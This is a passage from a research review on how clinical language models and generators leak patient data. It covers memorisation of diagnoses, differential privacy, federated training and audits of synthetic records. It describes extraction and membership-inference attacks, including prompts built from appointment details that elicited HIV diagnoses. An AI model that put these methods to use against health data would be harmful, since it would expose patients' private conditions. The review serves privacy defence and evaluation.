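With public facts alone, the AUROCs were close to chance. Adding appointment details raised them greatly for training patients but not for held-out patients, which is strong evidence of memorisation. For held-out patients, the AUROC with these details was about 0.62 for abortion and 0.50 for HIV. Depression was much harder to recover, with an AUROC of only 0.58 even for training patients, which was not significantly better than chance.

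These AUROCs cover only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, whether to confirm or deny it. For HIV, 62 of the 200 training patients had such a note. The published rates imply that the model correctly disclosed HIV for about 31 of the 91 training patients who had it, and abortion for about 58 of 101. It made no false disclosures of HIV and about one of abortion. For a training patient with HIV, somebody with an appointment reminder therefore had roughly a one in three chance of learning the diagnosis from a single prompt.

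However, an attacker could not assume that every disclosure was true. Only 0.9% of patients in the full training set had HIV, compared with nearly half of those tested. Finding no false disclosures among 109 patients is compatible with a false-disclosure rate as high as 2.7%. At that rate, only about one in ten disclosures across the full training set would be correct. The HIV comparison is also less well matched than the others, because the sex ratio differed noticeably between training and held-out patients with HIV.

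The model was also overfit. Validation loss was lowest after the first pass over the data, at 0.409, but Ronaghi and colleagues tested the model after the third, when validation loss had risen to 0.447 and training loss had fallen to 0.112. These losses mean that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 89% in training notes and 64% in held-out notes. Stopping after one pass would probably have reduced the leak, but perhaps not prevented it, because training loss was already less than half the validation loss at that point.

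### Template text and copied notes

When the prompt contained appointment details, 95.9% of the generated notes included at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's own training notes. The notes with such matches drew on an average of 2.81 different source notes, although the attacker had supplied the details of only one visit. When the prompt also included the opening sections of the latest note, the model copied more, and on average 85.6% of a generated note matched the patient's records. But the added sections did not make the diagnoses easier to recover.

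Much of the copied text reveals nothing private. Doctors use templates that contain standard phrases such as "negative for chest pain, shortness of breath". Ronaghi and colleagues classified 36% of the matching tokens as template text, rising to about 87.5% in the section that lists symptoms by body system. Of the matching passages, 45% also appeared in other patients' notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients.

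The researchers measured copying only for training patients. A model that has learned a practice's note templates could also match 30 tokens of a note from a patient outside the training data, so we don't know how much of the 95.9% reflects memorisation of the individual. The diagnosis test is better evidence because it includes held-out patients.

Doctors also copy text from a patient's previous note into the next one (copy-forward). Of the reproduced passages that were clinically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues think that copy-forward probably increases memorisation, which would fit Shilov and colleagues' finding that near-copies add to memorisation in text models. But the 37.5% doesn't establish this, because passages that the model failed to reproduce may recur just as often. The other 62.5% appeared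 word for word in only one note, so a model can evidently memorise a passage that wasn't copied exactly into another note.

### Leakage from other models of notes

Other studies also find that models reproduce clinical notes, though with weaker controls. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026) tested Me-LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model whose training data included MIMIC-III notes. Given the first 50 tokens of a MIMIC-III text, the model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the rest in 15.32% of cases, compared with 0.10% for Llama 2, the general model it was built from. The comparison used a smaller version of Llama 2, which had presumably never learned the hospital's standard phrases, so the difference includes template text as well as memorised patient information.

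In a second test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 records from hospitals in the Yale New Haven system to diagnose patients. The table shows how often the models reproduced 30 consecutive tokens of a training record.

| Model | 50-token prompt | 500-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before fine-tuning | 0.00% | 7.24% |
| Llama 3, after fine-tuning | 2.29% | 28.17% |
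| Med-Llama-3, before fine-tuning | 0.00% | 8.82% |
| Med-Llama-3, after fine-tuning | 4.63% | 30.52% |

Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned Llama 3 reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers checked that each appeared in the patient's record, but they give no count for the model before fine-tuning, which might also have guessed some ages or repeated them from the prompt. In 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the source notes, they found 98 other sensitive details that software for removing names and dates would leave in place, including 19 references to alcohol or other substance use.

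Names can be hard to extract. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries, then prompted them with the 50 tokens before a patient's or doctor's name. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters produced the correct name only once, the same as before fine-tuning. When the prompt also included the name's first letter, the model produced 25 correct names before fine-tuning and 91 after. Knowing the surrounding text evidently helped attackers much less here than knowing a name and appointment did in the family-practice study.

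### Which differences could explain the gap

The family-practice model and the Boston models of coded events differ in almost every respect, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause.

| | Family-practice notes | Boston coded events | Boston, overtrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 26,948 | 228,508 | 1,000 |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 290 million | about 1.3 million |
| Parameters | 9 billion | 49.5 million | 49.5 million |
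| Parameters per patient | about 334,000 | about 217 | 49,500 |
| Parameters per training token | 9 | 0.17 | about 39 |
| Passes over the data | 3 | about 500 | about 1,100 |

Anyone who knows a patient's name and appointment can write the opening of a family-practice note. ETHOS keeps no names or dates, so an attacker has to supply some of the medical history instead. Stibbe and colleagues found that unique prefixes of coded events produced no excess disclosure of depression, so a unique opening alone does not seem to be enough to expose private information. But each of those prefixes occurs only once per pass through the training data, whereas a patient's name and date of birth can precede private text in every one of that patient's notes. This repetition could plausibly explain the difference. Ronaghi and colleagues did not train a model without identifiers or test which of the five appointment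 details mattered. Their prompts with appointment details also followed the layout of a real note, while those with only public facts, a name or medicines ended in the artificial phrase "patient note:". Some of the jump in results between the two kinds of prompt may therefore come from the layout.

Models can memorise de-identified notes. Me-LLaMA reproduced text from such notes, but an attacker would need part of a note to prompt the model.

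Copying earlier notes forward can repeat a whole paragraph about a patient, while a chronic illness in coded data may recur as only one or two tokens, unless its treatment is as repetitive as dialysis. No study covered here retrained a clinical model after removing the copies, so their effect is unproven for both notes and codes. Szep and colleagues found that how often a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they extracted it. However, they counted any name from the dataset as a match, and the model produced 9,638 matches before fine-tuning and 11,754 afterwards, so chance matches may have hidden an effect of repetition.

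The Boston model has a vocabulary of 4,509 tokens, while Llama 3 has about 128,000. If all tokens were equally likely, each would carry about 12 bits in the Boston model and 17 in Llama 3, a modest difference. In practice, the tokens in family-practice notes were easier to predict than coded events. What the tokens can express probably matters more than the size of the vocabulary. A note can describe a family quarrel or quote a patient's words, which ETHOS tokens cannot. No experiment has varied the vocabulary while keeping the patients the same.

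Results from the usual copying test are also hard to compare between the two kinds of model, because their tokens cover different amounts of a patient's record. Thirty tokens of a note are roughly 20 words, but the entire record of the invented patient at the start of this report took only 31 tokens.

The family-practice model has about 50 times as many parameters per training token as the full-scale Boston model, although it also has to store what it learned from general text. There is some direct evidence that larger models reproduce more of their training data. Li and colleagues prompted two versions of Meditron, another medical language model, with clinical guidelines from its training data. The version with 70 billion parameters reproduced 30 tokens in 21.78% of cases, compared with 10.48% for the version with 7 billion. This finding may not apply to patient records. In Szep and colleagues'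 tests on discharge summaries, fine-tuning did not consistently increase the extraction of names from models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

Stibbe and colleagues overtrained a model of coded events on 1,000 patients, and their experiment shows that codes offer no inherent protection when a model has enough capacity for each patient. But the experiment changed both the number of patients and the length of training at once. Llemr, a language model that takes coded events as input, is an intermediate case, and Nemecek and colleagues found only limited leakage from it.

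Extra passes through the training data increased memorisation of clinical notes too. Med-Llama-3 was most accurate on the Yale records after seven passes, when it reproduced 30 tokens in 7.53% of cases. By the tenth pass, this had risen to 11.61%. But the number of passes cannot explain why notes leak more than coded events, because the family-practice model made only three passes through its notes, while the Boston model made about 500 through its coded events. Even a paragraph copied into all 14 of a patient's notes would occur only 42 times in training. One possible reason for the difference is that the family-practice model started from Qwen, which could already write fluent English and had only to learn what was specific to these notes, while the Boston model started from random weights.

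A fairer comparison would train one model on patients' notes and another of the same size on the same patients' coded events, for the same number of passes, and test both on held-out patients. The Boston hospital's collections contain both kinds of record, so researchers could run this experiment without collecting new data.

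## Differential privacy and its cost in accuracy

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much one unit of data can change the trained model, however unusual that data is and whatever attack somebody later invents. Early stopping and deduplication can reduce memorisation, but they give no such guarantee to any particular patient. Differential privacy lowers accuracy, and its guarantee covers a whole patient only if the developer designs the training for that purpose.

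### What the guarantee promises

Take two training sets that are identical except for one unit of data, such as one record or one patient. Training involves random choices, so each set can lead to many different models. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, give the standard definition. A training method is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of training sets and every possible event $\mathcal{E}$,

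$$\Pr[\mathcal{E}\mid\text{unit included}]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{E}\mid\text{unit left out}]+\delta$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The event can be anything about the finished model, for instance that it gives HIV a probability above 50% when someone enters a certain prompt. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, including the unit can make the event at most 1.11 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. At $\varepsilon=1$ the factor is 2.72, and at $\varepsilon=8$ it is 2,981.

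Developers often set $\delta$ to one divided by the number of records, as Knolle and colleagues did. This is less cautious than it looks, because a program that published one randomly chosen record in full would also satisfy the definition of differential privacy at that $\delta$. DP-SGD, the usual training method, doesn't fail in this way, but a smaller $\delta$ is still safer.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

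DP-SGD stands for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It changes ordinary training so that no unit can pull the weights far in any step:

1. Put each unit into the batch at random, with a small fixed probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g$ for each unit in the batch.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a chosen length $C$, by multiplying it by $\min(1,\,C/\lVert g\rVert)$.
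4. Average the gradients and add random noise to every coordinate, with a standard deviation of $\sigma C/B$, where $B$ is the expected batch size and $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
5. Update the weights with the noisy average.
6. Add this step's privacy loss to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen $\varepsilon$.

Suppose $C$ is 1 and the batch has 1,000 patients. A patient with a routine history might have a gradient of length 0.4, which the method leaves unchanged. A patient with a rare disease might have one of length 5, which the method shortens to 1. Neither patient can then move the average gradient by more than 0.001. If $\sigma$ is 1, the noise in any one direction also has a standard deviation of 0.001, so an observer of this step could not reliably tell whether either patient was in the batch. The evidence builds up over thousands of steps, so the method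 needs the running total. Random sampling slows this build-up, because an attacker doesn't know which steps used the patient's data.

### The limit on membership inference

The limit on attacks follows directly from the definition. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the event that an attack flags a certain patient as having been in the training data. If the patient was in the data, the probability of this event is the true-positive rate. If not, it is the false-positive rate. Therefore

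$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta$$

This holds even for an attacker who has the weights and knows every other patient's record, because an attack can only calculate something from the model. The table ignores $\delta$, and its last column uses the earlier example of a city where 5% of residents are in the training data.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Highest reliability of an accusation, at any cut-off |
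|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 28% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 74% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.4% |

At $\varepsilon=1$, even the best possible attack would be wrong in about seven of every eight membership claims. At $\varepsilon=8$, the formula allows a true-positive rate of 298%, which imposes no limit because a rate cannot exceed 100%. The reversed inequality gives a limit of 99.97%, which is hardly more useful.

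Measured attacks usually do much worse than this. The standard proof for DP-SGD allows for an attacker who sees the noisy gradient at every step, and for a unit whose gradient always reaches the full length $C$. Most real attackers see only the finished model, and most patients' gradients are shorter. Even when Steinke and colleagues observed every step, their audit demonstrated less than half of the theoretical $\varepsilon$. A developer who chooses $\varepsilon=8$ because current attacks fail may therefore leave patients exposed if attacks improve.

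### Records, windows and patients

Differential privacy protects whichever unit the developer chooses. If that unit is a single record, a patient with five records gets much less protection. Removing one record can change a probability by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so removing all five can change it by up to $e^{5\varepsilon}$. A guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$ for each record therefore weakens to about $\varepsilon=5$ for the patient. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack's highest possible true-positive rate rises from 0.27% to about 15%, and the effective $\delta$ grows about 86-fold.

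Many private models protect units of this kind. For the medical chatbot *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026), the unit is one training example from a conversation between a doctor and a patient. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) studies models that assign diagnosis codes and also clips the gradient of each example, with $\varepsilon$ between 2 and 6. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a general language model with a billion parameters, has a guarantee of $\varepsilon\le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its developers sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately, so the guarantee for a short document with seven copies would weaken to an $\varepsilon$ of about 14.

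For patient trajectories, the natural unit of protection would be a training window, but this would give the weakest protection to patients with the longest medical histories, who have the most information to expose. The median patient in the Boston training set has 337 tokens, which fit in one window of 2,048. The longest trajectory has 221,352 tokens and would fill 109 windows. At $\varepsilon=1$ per window, this patient's guarantee would be about $\varepsilon=109$, which is too weak to be useful.

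Even these figures hold only if the developer cuts each record into separate windows. In the ETHOS-style training that Placidi and colleagues used as their baseline, a window can start at any token in the stream. A median patient's record therefore overlaps 2,385 possible windows, and under a per-window guarantee each would count as a different unit.

The stream also puts several patients in one window, which prevents per-patient clipping. Clipping a patient's influence requires a gradient that depends on that patient alone, but the gradient of a shared window depends on everyone in it. A patient left out of the batch could therefore still affect the model through a window shared with another patient.

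Ganesh and colleagues studied the same problem in emails. If a developer assigns each email only to its sender, a message asking Bob how he is recovering from surgery leaves Bob unprotected. The researchers instead assign each email to everyone involved, then select a set of emails in which nobody appears more than $k$ times. Finding the largest such set is computationally hard in general, but a simple greedy method, which tends to select emails involving fewer people, did about as well as the alternatives in most of their tests. Clinical notes raise similar difficulties, for example when a note in a child's record describes a parent's illness.

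With coded events, a developer can restrict each window to one patient. Placidi and colleagues tried this without differential privacy, filling unused space with padding. Across four clinical tasks, the average AUROC was 0.839, compared with 0.844 for the mixed stream, and F1 was 0.419, compared with 0.420. Results varied more between training runs, but separating patients evidently reduced average performance only slightly.

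### Ways to protect a whole patient

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, describes two ways to extend a guarantee from records to people. A developer can train with record-level protection and then calculate the weaker guarantee for each person, or limit the number of records per person before training, to as few as one. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses another method on a collection of emails, sampling people at each step, averaging the loss over a limited number of each person's emails, and clipping the gradient of each person's average loss.

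| Method | What a clinical model would lose |
|---|---|
| Calculate the patient's guarantee afterwards | No data, but a promise of $\varepsilon=1$ to the patient with 109 windows requires about 0.009 per window, and therefore a great deal of noise |
| Keep one record per patient | Everything else in the patient's history |
| Keep at most $b$ records per patient | History beyond the limit, mostly from the sickest patients; the noise must also cover $b$ records |
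| Clip one averaged gradient per patient | No record permanently, but a long history counts for no more than a short one |

The last method seems best suited to patient trajectories because it can draw different windows from a long record at different steps. But it lowers accuracy even before noise is added. When Placidi and colleagues gave every patient an equal share of the training targets, with one patient per window, average AUROC was 0.810. It was 0.834 with shares proportional to record length, and up to 0.854 with shares in between. These were single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

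No method covers everything that could leak. Knolle and colleagues point out that duplicate entries for one patient, and inherited similarities between relatives, weaken the protection of differential privacy. ETHOS calculates its decile boundaries and vocabulary from the training data before training starts. DP-SGD does not protect that step, so rare codes in the vocabulary could still expose a patient.

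### Record-level and patient-level protection in practice

Knolle and colleagues applied differential privacy in both of their 2026 studies of diagnostic classifiers. In the June study, they used record-level protection on electrocardiograms (ECGs) and mammograms, again training 200 models for each setting. Stronger protection made membership inference less successful for all patients. But at $\varepsilon=1$, the attack's AUROC for some patients was above the maximum that the guarantee allows for one record. This is consistent with the guarantee, because those patients could have several records. The mammogram dataset has 360,159 images from 19,429 women, an average of 18.5 each. Perhaps more surprisingly, Knolle and colleagues found no such excess in most of their settings.

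The September study compared the two kinds of protection on two ECG collections. For patient-level protection, the researchers kept only each patient's latest training record. This removed about 70% of each collection, reducing the smaller from 475,512 recordings to 146,332 and the larger from 6,147,511 to 1,767,104. They trained models at $\varepsilon$ values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and tested whether a patient's old records changed predictions about new ones.

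| | Record-level protection | Patient-level protection |
|---|---|---|
| Later records affected at $\varepsilon=1$ | A substantial share | None |
| Later records affected at $\varepsilon=1{,}000$ | Still affected, with some changes above 40 percentage points | Two in the smaller collection, none in the larger |

At $\varepsilon=1{,}000$ the formal guarantee is meaningless, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why there was almost no effect. Keeping one recording per patient also removed near-copies that may encourage memorisation. In the smaller collection, inclusion at this setting still changed predictions for 74,070 of the training recordings, but almost never for later recordings. The experiment is good evidence for protecting patients instead of records, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from differential privacy and how much from deleting repeated recordings.

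Diagnostic accuracy fell as protection became stronger. Knolle and colleagues plot this loss but do not give figures for it, and they think they have overestimated it. Training the patient-level models meant discarding most of the data as well as adding noise, and the researchers tuned the training settings only at $\varepsilon=100$. They also had to shrink the network from 14 million parameters to 1.9 million to make the experiments feasible.

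### How much accuracy it costs

*Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 medical studies. Models for well-structured images could keep their performance under strong privacy protection, but accuracy often fell severely at strict privacy settings, particularly with complex or less-studied kinds of data.

The most detailed recent figures come from chest X-rays. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned classifiers on five datasets from four countries, starting from several sets of initial weights. The network has 49.5 million parameters, the same number as the Boston model of coded events. The table shows mean AUROC across the five datasets.

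| Starting point | No privacy | $\varepsilon\le 9$ | $\varepsilon\le 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 |
| Unlabelled natural images | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 |
| Other chest X-rays, private pre-training | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 |
| Other chest X-rays, ordinary pre-training | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 |

A model pre-trained on chest X-rays loses about 5 points of AUROC at the strictest privacy setting, while one trained from random weights learns almost nothing. For the two models pre-trained on X-rays, most of the loss is present at $\varepsilon\le 9$. Relaxing $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 9 would give up nearly all the formal protection and regain only about one point.

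A serious weakness of the best row is that its guarantee doesn't cover the patients whose X-rays the developers used for pre-training. *VaultGemma* warns that private fine-tuning alone can therefore create a false sense of security. The guarantee in the row with private pre-training does cover the pre-training data, but it protects each X-ray rather than each patient.

These results are discouraging for a first private model of coded events. The Boston model started from random weights, and no large public collection of medical events is free of patients' data. A developer could pre-train on synthetic records, but only if they were generated by a private method. However, the results come from image classifiers, and next-token prediction gives a model far more to learn from in each record than five diagnostic labels do.

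### Why larger datasets help

DP-SGD adds noise to the gradient for every parameter, so the noise vector has length about $\sigma C\sqrt{d}/B$ for a model with $d$ parameters. The average clipped gradient has length at most $C$. VaultGemma's developers used a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an average batch of 517,989 sequences, which makes the noise about 4% of that maximum.

No developer could match this with the Boston data, since the average VaultGemma batch has more than twice as many examples as Boston has training patients. Suppose a developer trained the Boston model for 1,000 steps, with all 228,508 patients in every batch and a patient-level guarantee of $\varepsilon=2$. By a rough calculation that sets $\delta$ to one over the number of patients, the noise vector would be about twice as long as the longest possible average gradient. With ten times as many patients, it would be a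 little over a fifth as long as that gradient. Noise partly cancels over many steps, so training can succeed even when the noise exceeds the gradient. But a cohort like Stanford's, with 2.57 million patients, is a much better candidate for private training than a single hospital, because the noise is smaller relative to the gradient.

VaultGemma's developers also fitted a scaling law to smaller training runs. It predicts the final loss from the model's size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size, and its prediction for the full model was within 1% of the actual loss. A similar law for clinical models would let a hospital estimate the loss before paying for a full training run.

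Training at large scale has not eliminated the loss of accuracy from differential privacy. VaultGemma was trained on 13 trillion tokens, yet its developers compare its usefulness to that of models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, without privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday social reasoning (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 |
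| Completing descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 |
| Factual trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 |

The two models have the same nominal size but different training recipes, so privacy does not explain the whole difference. Still, the largest loss was on trivia, which depends on facts that may appear in few documents. The benefit was that in about a million tests with 50-token prompts, VaultGemma never reproduced the next 50 tokens of its training data, even approximately. Every earlier non-private Gemma model did so at a detectable rate.

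### Small groups and rare diseases

Average accuracy can hide a greater loss for small groups, because clipping shortens unusual gradients and a few patients cannot outweigh the noise. In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2021), an early study of X-ray classification and of predicting death in hospital, Suriyakumar and colleagues found steep losses of accuracy and showed that large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on predictions. Mohammadi and colleagues found similar disparities in later work, but most of the 74 studies they reviewed did not examine subgroups. Good pre-training seems to help here too. In the chest X-ray experiments, privately trained models performed best for the worst-served age or sex group when they had first had ordinary pre-training on other X-rays.

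Knolle and colleagues regard a trade-off between privacy and accuracy as inevitable for rare diseases, but they are optimistic about differential privacy because recent models have achieved strong guarantees with little loss of accuracy. These views can both be right, because differential privacy limits how much any one patient's data can affect a model. Suppose only one training patient has an inherited disorder, and that without this patient a model learns which drug treats it in only 1% of training runs. At a patient-level $\varepsilon$ of 1, including the patient can raise this to at most about 2.7%. No algorithm with the same guarantee can exceed this limit, because a model that reliably learned the link would also reveal that the patient was in the training data.

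With five such patients, the definition allows the model to learn the link in up to 99% of runs, although DP-SGD would probably need many more than five because of the noise. If the disorder affects one person in 200,000, the Boston data would contain about one case and Stanford's cohort about 13. A private model can therefore learn about rarer disorders from a larger dataset, but that dataset will also include still rarer disorders with a single patient each. For those, a hospital has to choose between the patient's privacy and the model's knowledge, or give doctors the information in another way, such as a published treatment guideline.

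### Private models of patient histories

*Privacy-Preserving Generative Modeling and Clinical Validation of Longitudinal Health Records* (Ballyk, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes DP-TimeGAN, a differentially private generator of longitudinal records trained on vital signs from intensive care and the test results of 421 people with kidney disease. One of its networks invents records while another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Kidney specialists rated real and invented histories about equally well. On simple artificial waves, however, a classifier could tell the private model's output from the original waves more easily than it could the ordinary model's (a score of 0.213 against 0.089, where lower is better).

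The guarantee was weak, with $\varepsilon$ between 10 and 20. At 10, including one patient can make a given outcome 22,000 times as likely. Ballyk and colleagues also applied differential privacy only in the discriminator. Two other networks learn directly from real records, and one of them produces the final output, so the stated $\varepsilon$ does not appear to cover the whole generator. They report that about 78% of the synthetic kidney records were not close copies of a real one, but low similarity does not guarantee privacy.

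Nobody appears to have published a clinical foundation model of coded events pre-trained with patient-level differential privacy. The loss of accuracy for such a model is therefore unknown. The benefit is also unknown, since the full-scale Boston model retained little about most patients even without a privacy guarantee. Differential privacy would matter most for the few patients whom the existing audits could have missed. A developer could test this by adding random labels to the records of a large cohort and training two models on them, one with per-patient clipping and noise and one without. Comparing the models on label recovery and on accuracy for rare diseases would show how much the protection helps patients and whose predictions become less accurate.

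## Restricted access, synthetic records and the decision to release

Without a patient-level privacy guarantee, a hospital has to control what its model leaks largely through its choice of what to release.

| What the hospital releases | What outsiders get | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The whole model, permanently | Everything, including attacks that need the weights, with no log of who tries them |
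| Query interface with probabilities | Next-token probabilities for any prompt | Membership, and any fact the model reproduces |
| Query interface with samples only | Generated continuations | The same facts, and rough probabilities for anyone who repeats a prompt |
| Access inside a secure environment | Results that staff have checked | Misuse by approved users, and whatever the checkers miss |
| Synthetic records | Invented patients | Traces of real patients in the invented ones |
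| A distilled model | A second model trained to imitate the first | Whatever the first model's predictions carry over |

Releasing a model's weights differs from offering access through an interface mainly in that it cannot be undone. A hospital can close an interface when somebody publishes a better attack, but it cannot recall a file that people have already downloaded. Synthetic records and distilled models are just as hard to withdraw once public, though they should contain less patient information.

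### Hiding probabilities and limiting queries

Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, tested whether a classifier's probabilities reveal which notes it was trained on. They trained the classifier on 8,066 de-identified notes from MIMIC-III to assign the 50 most common billing codes to discharge summaries. A membership attack using only the classifier's 50 probabilities for each note reached an AUROC of 0.79. The attack's true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by at most 47 percentage points. The test assumed a strong attacker who had learned how the classifier behaves on other notes from its training data. They advise against publishing a model with full probabilities if membership in its training data is sensitive.

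Hiding the probabilities of a generative model is less effective, because users can estimate them by sampling. If the invented patient's record raises the probability of metformin from 0.7 to 0.9, an attacker who knows what to expect without her record can easily detect the difference with 100 samples. Detecting the Boston model's average bias towards a training patient's true label, 50.4% instead of 50%, would take about 62,500 samples. A limit on queries therefore protects patients less the more the model has memorised their records.

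Limiting the number of queries does not prevent a leak that takes only one. The family-practice model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested disclosed HIV for about a third of the training patients who had it, using one generated note per patient. A strict limit would also hinder clinicians, since ETHOS simulates 100 futures to estimate one patient's risk. Requiring users to register and logging their prompts may help more, because a hospital can then notice somebody submitting the same patient's history thousands of times. But an attacker can spread queries over several accounts, and a single damaging prompt may look like ordinary clinical use.

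### Why federated training does not protect the finished model

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each computes an update on its own patients and sends only the update to a central server. This protects the records from a breach of a central database, but it changes little about what the model learns. In the simplest version, the server performs

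$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\sum_h\frac{n_h}{n}\,g_h$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_h$ is the average gradient at hospital $h$, $n_h$ is the number of patients it used, and $n$ is the total. The weighted sum equals the average gradient over all $n$ patients, so this is exactly the step the server would have taken with the pooled records. Anyone who attacks the finished model has the same chance of success either way. (Many systems let each hospital take several steps between exchanges, so the result is no longer identical, but the weights still come from the same records.)

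The updates also give attackers a new target, because an update from a small clinic may depend on only a few patients. Cryptography can hide each hospital's update from the server, but it does not change the final weights. Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024) make the same objection in *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* and expect that regulators may still hesitate over weight updates derived from private data.

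### Synthetic records from Delphi-2M

A hospital can withhold a model and publish synthetic patient records that the model generates. Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to generate 400,000 life histories from birth, assigning each person's sex at random, and trained a new model on these histories alone. The new model reached an average AUROC of 0.74 on real validation patients. They describe this as three percentage points below the original, although elsewhere they give the original's average as about 0.76. The result suggests that such data could be very useful to researchers.

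To assess privacy, Shmatko and colleagues compared the synthetic histories with the training data and found them no more similar to it than validation patients' histories were. Some synthetic histories partly overlapped with real ones, but only as much as the frequencies of diseases and their usual combinations would predict.

Delphi-2M is a favourable case because its coarse records contain few distinctive details and the model is small. Its estimated capacity is about 20 bits per participant, compared with about 780 bits per patient for the Boston model by the same method. A generator that writes out drugs, laboratory results and time gaps could leak much more.

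### What a distance to the nearest record can miss

Similarity checks usually start from the distance between a synthetic record $s$ and the closest training record:

$$D(s)=\min_i d(s,x_i)$$

A developer can compare the typical distance from synthetic records to the training records with the typical distance to held-out records. If the synthetic records are closer to the training records, the generator has probably overfitted.

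Individual patients may still be exposed even if the distances match. Suppose 20 of 20,000 synthetic records are exact copies of real ones. They make up only 0.1% of the release, so the median distance hardly changes, yet the hospital has published 20 patients' records. A synthetic record can also leak information while being far from every real record by this measure. For example, it might combine one real patient's inherited disorder, unusual drug and HIV diagnosis with 300 events that never happened to that patient. Anyone who recognised the patient from the disorder and the drug could then learn about the HIV diagnosis.

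Stibbe and colleagues cite expert guidance that similarity between records is not by itself a valid measure of the risk of identifying someone. They did not test this themselves, but they compared the privacy tests of four generators that, like the Boston model, build records step by step: PromptEHR, HALO, CEHR-GPT and RawMed. The papers on all four report a "membership inference" test, but the procedures have little in common.

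| Generator | What the test measures | Whom it counts as a training patient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptEHR | How well a second model, trained on the synthetic data, predicts the patient's visits | A small neural network decides | AUROC 0.505 |
| HALO | Differences in codes, visit by visit, from the nearest synthetic record | The closest half of all patients | Accuracy 50.1% (outpatients), 49.2% (inpatients) |
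| CEHR-GPT | Differences in age, sex, race and the set of codes, ignoring order, timing and repetition | Anyone at a distance below 5 | Accuracy 49.97% |
| RawMed | Mismatched tokens, position by position | Anyone below an unreported distance | Accuracy 49.8% and 49.7% (two datasets) |

All the results are close to chance, but some of the tests could hardly have produced anything else. In CEHR-GPT's test, two patients of the same age, sex and race count as close only if they differ in at most four codes. Few people with a long medical history will have a synthetic record that close to their own, and only 7% of records fell within the limit. If half the records came from training patients, the test's accuracy could not have exceeded 57%, even if every record it flagged was a correct hit. In RawMed's test, inserting one extra event can shift the events after it, so a near-copy may look like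 a different patient. The HALO paper also reports an attack based on the model's own probabilities, which is closer to the tests described earlier in this report, but it too summarises the result with an average.

### Generators trained on enough patients

The best evidence in favour of synthetic records is an audit by Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (February 2026), *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*. They trained four generators of different designs, including HALO, on intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. Each stay had nine measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, at 288 time points. The attackers saw 20,000 synthetic stays but not the generator.

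Most of the attacks look for patients who have unusually many synthetic neighbours. The better ones allow for how common such patients are:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{\text{density of synthetic records near }x}{\text{density of real records near }x}$$

The denominator serves the same purpose as the reference models in LiRA. To estimate it, the attacker needs real records from a similar population. Records from other American hospitals worked about as well as the Boston hospital's own, so the attacker doesn't need data from inside the hospital.

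When the generators had trained on fewer than 500 stays, some attacks succeeded, most often against Diffusion-TS, a diffusion model. With more than 500 stays, every attack performed close to chance. Zhumagambetov and colleagues conclude that such synthetic data can count as anonymous under conditions that a hospital can verify.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. As a check, the researchers ran the attacks with the real training data in place of synthetic data, which should have made the task easy. Two attacks still failed on sets of more than 250 stays, and a third attack failed at 16,000, so their failure against synthetic data is weak evidence that the data is safe. Other attacks passed the check, which makes their failure more informative. Most attacks on the time series also began by compressing each stay to 40 numbers, which may discard whatever made a patient unusual. The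 results are average AUROCs, which can hide a few exposed patients. All the generators were trained on data from one hospital.

The figure of 500 also cannot be a general rule for clinical models, because the overtrained Boston model memorised nearly all of its 1,000 patients' labels. A hospital would have to find the safe number for its own generator.

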